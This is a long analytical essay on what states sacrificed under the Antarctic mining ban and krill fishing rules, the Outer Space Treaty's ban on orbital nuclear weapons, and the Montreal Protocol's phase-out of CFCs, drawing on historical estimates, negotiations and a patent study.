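The 1959 treaty doesn't mention mining. In 1974 Kenneth Rush, who chaired a committee of senior officials, advised President Nixon in *U.S. Policy on Antarctic Mineral Resources* that mining was clearly a permitted peaceful use. The committee knew of no Antarctic mineral that anyone could extract economically, and of no government or company planning to try. Petroleum was the one possible exception, and even that would need large advances in technology.

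The committee still didn't want to give up the minerals. It rejected even a temporary moratorium because it thought this would build momentum for an indefinite one and shut the United States out. So the government placed some value on the option to mine, although it couldn't identify anything worth mining. The committee's prediction about momentum was good. In 1977 the treaty parties agreed to hold off voluntarily while they worked on rules.

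Estimates of Antarctica's oil were little better than guesses. A widely quoted American estimate from the 1970s was 45 billion barrels of oil and 115 trillion cubic feet of gas under the West Antarctic continental shelf, but nobody had drilled an exploration well. Scientific drilling in the Ross Sea had found only traces of gas. Without a known deposit, nobody could reliably estimate the cost of extraction. Ice about two kilometres thick on average covers nearly all the land, the continental shelf is unusually deep, and icebergs scrape the seabed where pipelines and wellheads would go. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, thought commercial mining unlikely for decades.

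Governments nonetheless spent six years negotiating the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA), which they finished in Wellington in June 1988. Companies could have prospected after giving notice, but nobody could have explored or mined an area until every member of a new commission agreed to open it. A smaller committee would then have decided on permits. Any state that claimed Antarctic territory could stop CRAMRA from taking effect by refusing to join.

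Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign CRAMRA, the convention to regulate mining in Antarctica, and France soon joined it. An Argentine supply ship had leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska in March. These spills made the environmental case much easier to put to voters. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, also disliked the convention's effect on Australia's claim to revenue from its own Antarctic sector. In 1991 the parties signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The United States, which had favoured CRAMRA, withheld its agreement until the others added a way to leave the protocol. The protocol took effect in January 1998.

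Giving up mining was the closest states came to a real sacrifice in Antarctica. Governments that expected the minerals to be worthless forever wouldn't have spent six years negotiating rules for extracting them (CRAMRA), or insisted on a way out of the mining ban. But there are two reasons to think they gave up little. First, profits decades away were worth little at the time. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar of profit in 2048 was worth about six cents in 1991. Second, mining was unlikely without some kind of agreement, since few companies would invest billions in a site whose ownership several governments disputed. Once Australia and France had rejected CRAMRA, the realistic alternative to a ban was probably continued delay.

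### What can change in 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though press reports often say it expires in 2048. The parties can change it at any time if all those with a vote agree. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any party with a vote may call a conference to review it, and the threshold for adopting a change falls.

The threshold for changing the mining ban would still be high. A majority of all parties would have to vote for the change, including three quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the current voting parties, including all 26 of those states, would then have to ratify the change before it took effect. The ban also stays in place unless binding rules for mining are in force.

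The United States obtained only a narrow exit. If a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment hasn't taken effect after three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Nobody could lawfully leave this way before 2053, and a government would first have to win over 20 of the 26.

A more immediate worry is that a state may prospect for oil and gas and call it scientific research. In 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, reported new seismic surveys off East Antarctica and estimated that the basins Russian geologists had studied held about 70 billion tonnes of hydrocarbons. In May 2024 a British parliamentary committee was told of 511 billion barrels, which is the same quantity at 7.3 barrels to the tonne. A British minister told the committee that Russia had given assurances that the work was scientific. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said his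 country would firmly oppose any commercial exploitation.

At $70 a barrel, 511 billion barrels would be worth about $36 trillion before production costs. The forgone value could still be zero, because no one has shown that recoverable oil exists there or that anyone could produce it for less than $70 a barrel. Seismic surveys serve science and oil exploration equally well, so inspectors can't determine Russia's intent by looking at the ship. The surveys do suggest that at least one party thinks the option of extracting oil is worth preserving.

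### Where the money already is

The 1959 treaty did not restrict fishing or whaling. Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas. Whaling was then the region's main industry, and Soviet fleets had taken part in it since the Second World War, so the drafters left it to other agreements and banned activities of doubtful value.

Fishing needed its own convention, which has been in force since April 1982. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) traces it to growing commercial interest in Antarctic fisheries. The convention set up the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which has 27 members and decides by consensus. Whales, seals and penguins eat krill, a small crustacean that people catch mainly for fish feed and omega-3 supplements.

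In 1991 CCAMLR set a threshold of 620,000 tonnes a year for the South Atlantic fishery, above which it would have to divide the catch among smaller areas. It calculated the threshold by adding together the largest catch ever taken in each part of the fishery, so fleets could keep fishing as much as they had before. Since 2007 fleets have not been allowed to exceed the threshold until members agree on how to divide the catch. They didn't reach it until 2025.

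A second limit took effect much earlier. From 2009, no more than 155,000 tonnes, a quarter of the 620,000, could come from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. In 2024 members failed to agree to renew this rule, and it lapsed.

| Season | Catch around the Peninsula (tonnes) | Whole South Atlantic fishery (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154,330 | 213,656 |
| 2015 | 154,177 | 225,632 |
| 2020 | 157,081 | 450,781 |
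| 2024 | 164,641 | 498,350 |
| 2025 | 359,266 | 624,918 |

From 2013 to 2024 the Peninsula catch stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes, close to the limit, while the total catch more than doubled. In the first season without the rule, the Peninsula catch more than doubled too. This is among the clearest evidence that an Antarctic rule held states back from something they wanted to do. States gave up fairly little by complying, because their boats could fish elsewhere. In 2025 the boats largely abandoned the waters around South Georgia, where they had caught 157,000 tonnes the year before.

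The overall cap on krill catches has held so far, even though it now limits how much the fleets catch. The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early, with the catch less than 1 percent over the cap. It closed on 12 August in 2026, according to The Fish Site (2026). The boats caught about 71,000 tonnes after July in 2024, and in June and July of 2025 they were fishing at roughly twice the previous year's pace, so the first closure may have reduced their catch by between 70,000 and 150,000 tonnes, or up to a quarter of the year's catch. Norway and China, which together took 89 percent of the 2025 catch, both stopped fishing. The industry has reason to complain, because the cap is only about 11 percent of the commission's own precautionary catch limit and less than 1 percent of the estimated krill stock, according to Maritime Review (2026).

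The consensus rule is a big reason the Peninsula limit ended while the cap remains. The Peninsula limit needed renewing, so it ended when states failed to agree. The cap has no end date, so it stays in place unless states agree to change it, and the same is true of the mining ban. Two seasons are a short test, though, and the cap may come under more pressure if the fleets keep growing.

Toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, is worth far more per tonne than krill. In the late 1990s illegal boats caught more of it than licensed ones. From 2000 the commission required documents tracking each catch from the boat to the importer, and illegal fishing fell sharply. Many of the offenders were private boats flying the flags of countries outside the commission, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether member states keep costly promises. Members clashed in 2021, when Russia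 blocked the catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia. Britain, which governs the island, licensed boats anyway, and the United States refused to import the fish.

Members have found it much harder to agree on new restraint. In 2009 they committed to a network of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean, and they have since created two. They agreed to the larger one, in the Ross Sea, in 2016, only after its sponsors had shrunk it, allowed some research fishing for krill and accepted a 35-year term. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve.

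*China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) reports that China and Russia have blocked new reserves for a decade. In 2026 China proposed its own reserve. Members will hold extra talks on the Peninsula reserve and krill rules before the 2027 meeting, according to *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026). Present commercial value explains only part of this deadlock. China has a large and growing krill fleet, but Russia caught no South Atlantic krill in 2025, and Norway, which caught the most, has proposed a reserve in the Weddell Sea.

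## What did states give up under the Outer Space Treaty?

The US State Department, in *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, calls the Outer Space Treaty a "nonarmament" treaty. It kept nuclear weapons out of space, where nobody had yet stationed any, so no government had to scrap a weapon to comply. Governments gave up the option of putting certain things in space later, and how much they gave up depends on what that option was worth.

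### What the treaty bans and what it allows

The treaty's text, in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, is much stricter about the Moon than about orbit. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where soldiers may still do scientific work. In orbit and in open space, it bans only weapons of mass destruction. No state may claim territory anywhere in space, even by using or occupying it.

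The treaty still allows many military uses of space. It doesn't affect ballistic missiles, because they cross space without going into orbit. It also allows spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit and most weapons for destroying satellites. Buono (2025) reports in *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a history of the negotiations, that India thought it "disastrous" that the American draft left out conventional weapons. Mongolia agreed, but the superpowers didn't add these weapons to the ban.

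Parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon after giving reasonable notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite. At the 1967 Senate hearings, Cyrus Vance, speaking for the administration, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons without being noticed. He thought this tolerable because so few weapons wouldn't be a significant threat.

### How useful was a bomb in orbit?

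A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it passes near any particular target only occasionally. In an attack, a rocket must slow the bomb at the right moment so that it falls out of orbit. A steep descent is more accurate than a shallow one, which may miss by miles, but it needs more propellant and so leaves less weight for the warhead.

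American intelligence agencies assessed orbital bombs in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), three months before the United Nations first called for a ban on them. They thought only about half the bombs the Soviet Union could then put into orbit would land within 5 to 10 nautical miles (9 to 19 kilometres) of the target. The same rocket, used as an ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), would carry at least as powerful a warhead and be more accurate and reliable. The bombs would stay in orbit for between a week and several months. If ground controllers lost contact with one, it would eventually come down at an unpredictable place.

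Orbital bombs were also expensive. The estimate put the cost of keeping five to ten of them in orbit at $0.5–1 billion a year, or roughly $100 million per bomb, after an initial investment of about $1 billion. The United States had about forty main bomber bases, so keeping even one bomb in orbit for each base would have cost about $4 billion a year at that rate. The Soviet Union was spending $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines. Most of the forty bombs would also have been out of position at any given moment.

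A *fractional orbital bombardment system* (FOBS) avoids some of these problems. It launches a warhead into a very low orbit and brings it down before it completes an orbit. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told reporters on 3 November 1967 that the Soviet version could fly too low for some American radars to detect and arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ICBM (McNamara 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). Nobody could tell where it would land until its braking rocket fired, about three minutes from the target. But it would be much less accurate than an ICBM and carry only a fraction of the payload.

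| | ICBM | FOBS | Bomb kept in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Arc reaching about 800 miles up | Less than one orbit, about 100 miles up | Repeated orbits for a week to several months |
| Accuracy | Best of the three | Too poor to attack missile silos | About half within 5–10 nautical miles |
| Warhead on the same rocket | Largest | Much smaller | No larger than on an ICBM |
| Warning | About 15 minutes | About 3 minutes, or 15 with newer radars | Visible in orbit beforehand, then minutes |
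| Under the treaty | Allowed | Treated as allowed | Banned |

The main advantage an orbital bomb might have offered was the ability to survive a surprise attack, and missile submarines were a good substitute for that. They are hard to find, whereas a satellite is visible and follows a predictable path. McNamara also pointed out that a weapon left in orbit would be exposed to attack and would give the other side extra warning.

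### Did it look cheap at the time?

American officials had a low opinion of orbital bombs well before they agreed to ban them. In 1955, two years before the first satellite, a National Security Council report said that satellites would "always be a poor choice" for attacking the ground. Eisenhower's science advisers were also dismissive in 1958. When two Air Force generals proposed research on orbital bombardment that year, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, forbade the Air Force to include it in its plans. *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono, 2025) traces these early judgements and the dissent from them.

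In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future and that the United States had no programme to do it. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution against such weapons thirteen months later, and the 1967 treaty made the ban binding. So at least in Washington, giving up orbital bombs seemed a small sacrifice even before the ban.

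The Air Force disagreed, but its case was mostly about future uses of space. It wanted to hold space as the new high ground and ran a series of studies of weapons in orbit and on the Moon. In 1959 it finished a secret study of exploding an atomic bomb on the Moon, partly to impress the rest of the world. Roy Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's new research agency, told Congress that twenty years of work might produce a death ray, and that a satellite would be an excellent place for it. Two Air Force engineers answered complaints about cost by saying that a country willing to spend like the ancient Egyptians could put the pyramids into orbit.

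Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, had a better argument for putting bombs in orbit. He thought they might strengthen deterrence by making an attacker less confident of escaping retaliation after a surprise attack. But even he doubted they would replace missiles, submarines or bombers.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban in 1962. They said that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and at sea, and that the Soviet Union could use a ban to develop orbital weapons in secret. Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State and Others* records that Kennedy reviewed their comments before approving the proposal that October. The intelligence agencies thought a significant Soviet orbital force unlikely in the 1960s because of cost and effectiveness, but declined to make a firm forecast for 1965 to 1970.

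The United States therefore gave up something of little immediate value and uncertain future value. It also protected itself in case it was wrong. In August 1963, Kennedy gave top priority to an Air Force system for destroying satellites, which neither the resolution nor the later treaty prohibited.

Gilpatric had warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union put weapons in orbit. He added that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. The situation he described is roughly what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but not otherwise. Such a state loses little by promising restraint, and it gains some confidence that the other side won't deploy weapons first.

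States also gave up little by agreeing not to put military bases on the Moon. The Apollo programme spent roughly $25 billion to land a few astronauts for short visits, and a permanent base with missiles would have cost far more. Some Air Force generals had argued that a lunar base would be nearly impossible to attack from Earth, but when governments agreed on the treaty, the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that there was "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon. Territorial claims might have been worth more, but mainly to whichever country arrived first. In 1966 neither superpower could be sure of arriving first, so the ban protected each of them from the other's claims.

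The negotiations are consistent with this. By the American ambassador's account, the two sides' drafts overlapped on about 80 percent of the text from the start, including the bans on nuclear weapons and territorial claims. The two sides bargained hardest over inspections on the Moon and access to satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted another party's tracking station to offer the same access to everyone. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, warned that if Moscow insisted on this, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign.

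### The weapon the Soviet Union kept

Soviet leaders wanted a weapon close to the one the treaty bans. Their engineers began work on the first of three fractional orbital designs in March 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that such a missile could come over the South Pole while the Americans watched the North. Neither the UN resolution of 1963 nor the treaty stopped the work. The first fully successful test took place two days before the signing in January 1967. Time's *The Space Bomb* reported that American trackers had followed eleven test launches since September 1966.

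McNamara thought the Soviet FOBS was probably aimed at the American bomber force, which was much larger than the Soviet one. A bomber can survive a missile attack only if it takes off in time, so a few extra minutes of surprise would help an attack on an airfield but not one on a city, which can't move. The United States had already begun to use over-the-horizon radars, which would restore about fifteen minutes of warning. According to *Military Significance of Soviet FOBS* (1967), a set of White House papers, infrared satellites were expected to start detecting missile launches directly in mid-1970.

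Some US experts were not reassured and told the *Washington Post* that the Soviet weapon could serve its purpose without passing the Pentagon's cost-effectiveness tests (Wilson 1967, *Calls for U.S. Counter-Weapon Intensify*). Another critic of McNamara, in *The Orbital Bombing System*, saw the weapon as a reason to build a large missile defence covering every direction.

The US government then had to decide whether the weapon broke the treaty. McNamara held that it didn't, because it came down before completing an orbit, but that leaving it up for several orbits would be a violation. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought the weapon clearly broke the treaty. The wording gave their view some support, since the treaty bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" without specifying how many orbits they must complete. The National Security Council staff preferred to treat FOBS as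 a kind of ICBM, which would presumably carry a warhead only in wartime. The weapons tested did not carry nuclear warheads. Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the staff, warned that accusations the government couldn't prove would discredit the treaty.

Washington's decision to call FOBS legal is important to the objection that the treaty lasted because it demanded little of states. The decision let the Soviet Union keep the only kind of orbital bombardment it is known to have wanted. A stricter reading would have required it to abandon a weapon it had spent years developing, and the treaty would have faced a serious test within months.

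The Soviet Union stopped testing fractional orbital missiles in 1971. Buono cites a 1991 report by Russia's strategic forces that attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left the Soviet Union less reason to attack from an unexpected direction. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, did explicitly ban the missiles, but by then the Soviet Union hadn't tested one for eight years.

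Several scholars have concluded that the treaty was easy to agree on. The historian Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Buono replies that the treaty gave later opponents of space weapons something to appeal to, and this point is well supported. Buono also argues that without agreed principles, rivalry might have pushed governments towards the armed space programme the US Air Force wanted. That is harder to accept for nuclear weapons in orbit, because the United States had already decided against them on military grounds and said so publicly.

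### Where space was worth more

If low value explains why governments accepted the ban, they should have refused to restrict activities in space that they valued more. Spy satellites are the clearest case. According to *National Security Action Memorandums*, Kennedy ordered a review of American policy in the space negotiations in 1962 because of the "great national security importance" of satellite reconnaissance. He wanted a position that would protect these programmes while allowing progress on disarmament. The Soviet Union had long called spying from above a violation of its sovereignty. By mid-1963 its own spy satellites had become useful, and it dropped the objection.

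A large benefit of the 1963 agreement for the United States was that the Soviet Union tacitly accepted American spy satellites. Officials could now distinguish "aggressive" satellites, which carried bombs, from military satellites that only watched. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the treaty would increase American military activity in space, partly because the United States would need more satellites to check on the Soviet Union.

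The ban also didn't cover weapons for attacking satellites. Both superpowers began testing them in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union fired a cannon from its Salyut-3 space station in the 1970s. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites and left a large cloud of debris. A UN resolution against destructive tests followed only in 2022, and it isn't binding (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*). Debris can hit anyone's satellites, so states have a common interest in stopping these tests, but they still haven't agreed to a binding ban.

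The US Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty, which bans claims to territory in space, by 88 votes to 0. By contrast, aerospace companies and space enthusiasts campaigned against the Moon Agreement of 1979. It called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and required an international regime to govern their exploitation and share the benefits equitably. A lawyer quoted in Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* warned that companies couldn't make large investments under rules that the future regime had yet to write.

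Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer for the opponents, advised the United States not to sign until other countries accepted a definition of "common heritage" that protected American interests. A senator asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition. According to the National Space Society's account of the hearing, Ratiner said it could not, but thought the Senate would want to know this before it approved the agreement.

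The United States, the Soviet Union and China all stayed out of the Moon Agreement. Race (2011), in *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection*, counted only 13 ratifications after three decades. Saudi Arabia, which joined later, left in 2024.

The Moon Agreement only partly fits the cost objection. Nobody was mining the Moon in 1979, and an official at the US Bureau of Mines had said that even pure platinum would cost too much to bring home. The Moon's resources had about as little present value as Antarctic minerals, which governments agreed in 1991 not to mine. But the Antarctic ban applied equally to every country, whereas under the Moon Agreement countries with the technology would share the proceeds with those without it. A state may accept that nobody will get a resource and still refuse to develop it for others. Disputes about who benefits can therefore prevent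 a treaty even when the resource has little present value and any proceeds are speculative.

Governments have since kept the rule against claiming territory while allowing for mining. A 2015 American law lets companies own and sell what they extract in space, and the United States maintains that this isn't a territorial claim. The Artemis Accords, principles adopted by the United States and its partners since 2020, take the same view. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* suggests that powerful states like the treaty's loose wording because it lets them interpret the treaty this way. It also describes a contract, potentially worth $300 million, under which the Finnish company Bluefors would buy helium-3 from Interlune, a company that hopes to mine it on the Moon. Such contracts still depend on unproven technology, but they give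 governments more reason to defend a reading of the treaty that permits mining.

### Has the banned weapon become more valuable?

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, but hadn't deployed it. Russia denied this. Stationing such a weapon in orbit would plainly violate the treaty. That April the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution restating the treaty's ban and urging states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia complained that the resolution should have covered all weapons in space, as a failed amendment had proposed. Barentine and Venkatesan think it possible that major powers already have nuclear weapons in space, but call the idea "speculative at best".

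The orbital bombs of the 1960s were a poor way to hit targets on the ground. The alleged Russian weapon would instead be used against satellites, and a nuclear explosion in space can disable many of them at once. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 248 miles above the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. Buono reports that the radiation damaged at least six satellites, including American, Soviet and British ones. Thousands of satellites are now in orbit, and armed forces depend heavily on them. Russia would have less to lose than the United States, which operates a clear majority of the working ones.

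The ban may therefore require Russia to give up more than the Soviet Union did in 1967. But Russia could keep the weapon on the ground and launch it in wartime. Starfish Prime was also launched from the ground, on a rocket from a Pacific island. If Russia kept to the treaty, it would lose some speed and surprise, but it could still attack satellites with a nuclear weapon.

The United States is planning to put missile interceptors in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty allows as long as they don't carry nuclear warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned missile defences in space until the United States left it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include the interceptors. They would try to destroy missiles soon after launch, and in 2026 they are still in development. In May 2025 Trump put the cost of the whole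 system at about $175 billion. Barentine and Venkatesan describe the project as the return of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s.

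## Were cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals available before the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol was more likely to cost its parties something than the Antarctic and space treaties were, because it restricted chemicals already used in household products, while the other two mostly restricted things that nobody was doing yet. American factories made 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and all of them contained CFCs. How much the treaty cost depends on what manufacturers could have used instead, and how soon.

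### What the protocol required

CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything, so from 1928 manufacturers used them to replace refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and to clean circuit boards. But CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where they break up and release chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, described the process in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957.

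Twenty-four governments and the European Commission signed the protocol in September 1987. Industrialised countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and freeze their use of halons, which were found in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The 50 percent figure was a compromise between the United States, which wanted a 95 percent cut, and the European Community, which wanted a freeze. Developing countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they had to start halving it.

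In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline forward to 1996 and began to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early group of replacements. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, count five amendments and six rounds of earlier deadlines between 1990 and 2016.

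### Why it looked cheap in Washington

The best evidence that the treaty cost little is an estimate the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, gives the EPA's figures for the United States, along with forecasts of global ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
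|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (1985 dollars) | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States (1985 dollars) | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs were cut by 50 percent. The details of a forecast that runs for almost two centuries don't deserve much trust, and the total benefit also depends on a low discount rate. But the benefits of acting alone could have been sixty times smaller and still have exceeded the cost.

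If the United States would have halved its CFC use anyway, the treaty required it to forgo almost no value, and the other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it. It still wanted a treaty because, according to the ozone forecasts, acting alone could have reduced the ozone loss in 2050 by about a third, but growing emissions elsewhere would have wiped out nearly all of that gain by 2100.

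It is less clear that the United States would have acted alone. In 1980 the EPA proposed freezing the remaining uses of CFCs, but American industry blocked the proposal. Still, the estimate influenced the decision in 1987. The Reagan administration was divided, with the budget office sceptical of strict controls, and a similar analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. American officials therefore thought the treaty was a bargain before they signed it.

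Sunstein concludes that the United States had no incentive to break the treaty. He is probably right, though the EPA's figures don't quite prove it. They give the value of American cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals if no other country made any, but the incentive to break the treaty depends on the value of those cuts when all the other countries had made theirs.

European governments were less convinced. Their manufacturers still put CFCs in spray cans and warned that restrictions would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was one of the world's largest producers, and its exports earned foreign currency. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of $235 billion for the protocol's cost up to 2060 and about $1.1 trillion for its benefits.

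### Were the cuts coming anyway?

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and its production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95 percent. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also passed similar bans before the Protocol. The bans cost very little because pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and other propellants did the same job. According to Andersen and colleagues, the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's spray makers switched voluntarily, with their government's support. Much of Europe had not yet switched in 1987, so it could make a good part of a 50 percent cut at almost no cost.

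In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler observed that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. They argued that some countries, especially the United States, had signed because it cost them little. Barrett had reached a similar view three years earlier from his theory that large agreements survive mainly where they change little. On this reading, governments would have made the protocol's cuts without it.

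The early cuts don't show that countries would have acted without a treaty, because companies and governments knew from 1986 that an international limit was likely and may have cut in anticipation. Sunstein, who otherwise agrees with Murdoch and Sandler, concedes that the treaty may have prompted some of these reductions. He also thinks that some countries would have cut less, or not at all, if others hadn't cut too.

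### Why DuPont supported a limit

DuPont, the American chemical company, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that commercial interest was a major reason for this.

The American ban on CFC sprays had left manufacturers with more capacity than they needed. Real prices didn't rise for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts, so it made little money on the two most common CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The replacements would be harder to make and would require plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Few rivals would be able to make them, so DuPont could expect higher profit margins. But nobody would buy the new chemicals while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments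 to restrict CFCs.

DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, since a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. Its officials thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market after the spray-can ban, while European companies kept selling.

DuPont says it followed the science. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company promised to stop making CFCs altogether. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years by then, so it may already have considered most of the financial effects.

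This evidence explains why the largest producer didn't fight the treaty. It also suggests that substitutes were expensive, though it is sometimes taken to show that they were cheap. DuPont hoped to profit because the replacements would have a high price and its customers would have to pay it.

### What the chemists had and what they lacked

Since the 1930s, chemists had known of the kinds of molecules that were candidates to replace CFCs. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms in each molecule. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, and in 1988 American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging.

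For most refrigerators and car air conditioners, though, no replacement was ready. Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. It found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the threat of regulation faded around 1981, DuPont and other companies stopped the work. DuPont resumed it in 1986, spending more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

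Around 1981 manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated three to five times, and Maxwell and Briscoe report projections of five to ten times. CFCs cost at most $1.75 a kilogram, so even at ten times the price a kilogram of refrigerant would have cost less than $16 extra, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Manufacturers worried more about having to replace compressors and other equipment before it wore out.

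They also worried that the new chemicals might not work. In March 1988 DuPont officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away. Their best hope for refrigeration, HFC-134a, still had to pass years of safety tests. The company had recently found, partway through testing, that a promising solvent for the electronics industry was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

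In 1988 the industry didn't expect to produce HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990. So when governments signed the treaty in 1987, the chemistry was known, but there were no products yet for the hardest uses. The governments expected substitutes to be affordable but couldn't be sure.

### Counting patents before and after 1987

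If substitutes had been ready before the treaty, there should have been little left to invent. Dugoua (2025) tested this in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* by searching 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 possible CFC substitutes.

A rise after 1987 could simply reflect a boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a list of chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these chemicals in many of the same ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty, then measured how much more the substitutes' counts rose than the pollutants' did.

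From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, a rise of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. Scientific articles rose by more than 500 percent. The effect becomes clear in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, about as soon as one could expect new research to produce either.

More than a third of the patents mention several substitutes, so this method counts some patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single chemical and compared it with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to match its history before the treaty. This gave smaller increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. These figures are probably safer to use, but they still mean research more than doubled.

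European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and were waiting for a treaty to make them valuable. Dugoua reasons that such companies would have rushed to patent their inventions as soon as governments signed, before a rival could. But monthly patent counts rose gradually, and 87 percent of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. DuPont and its American rival Allied may have had a head start, since they filed some important patents within weeks of the signing, but most of their patents came from 1989 onwards.

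Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the increase in patents either, because patents rose about as sharply for substitutes used only in industrial processes, which consumers never see.

Dugoua's results are strong evidence that finished substitutes were not available before the protocol, but weaker evidence about what the protocol itself achieved. Her comparison also includes the effects of other developments after 1987, such as the proof in 1988 that CFCs caused the ozone hole, later amendments to the protocol and new American laws. If the United States would have regulated CFCs without a treaty, some of the research on substitutes would have happened anyway.

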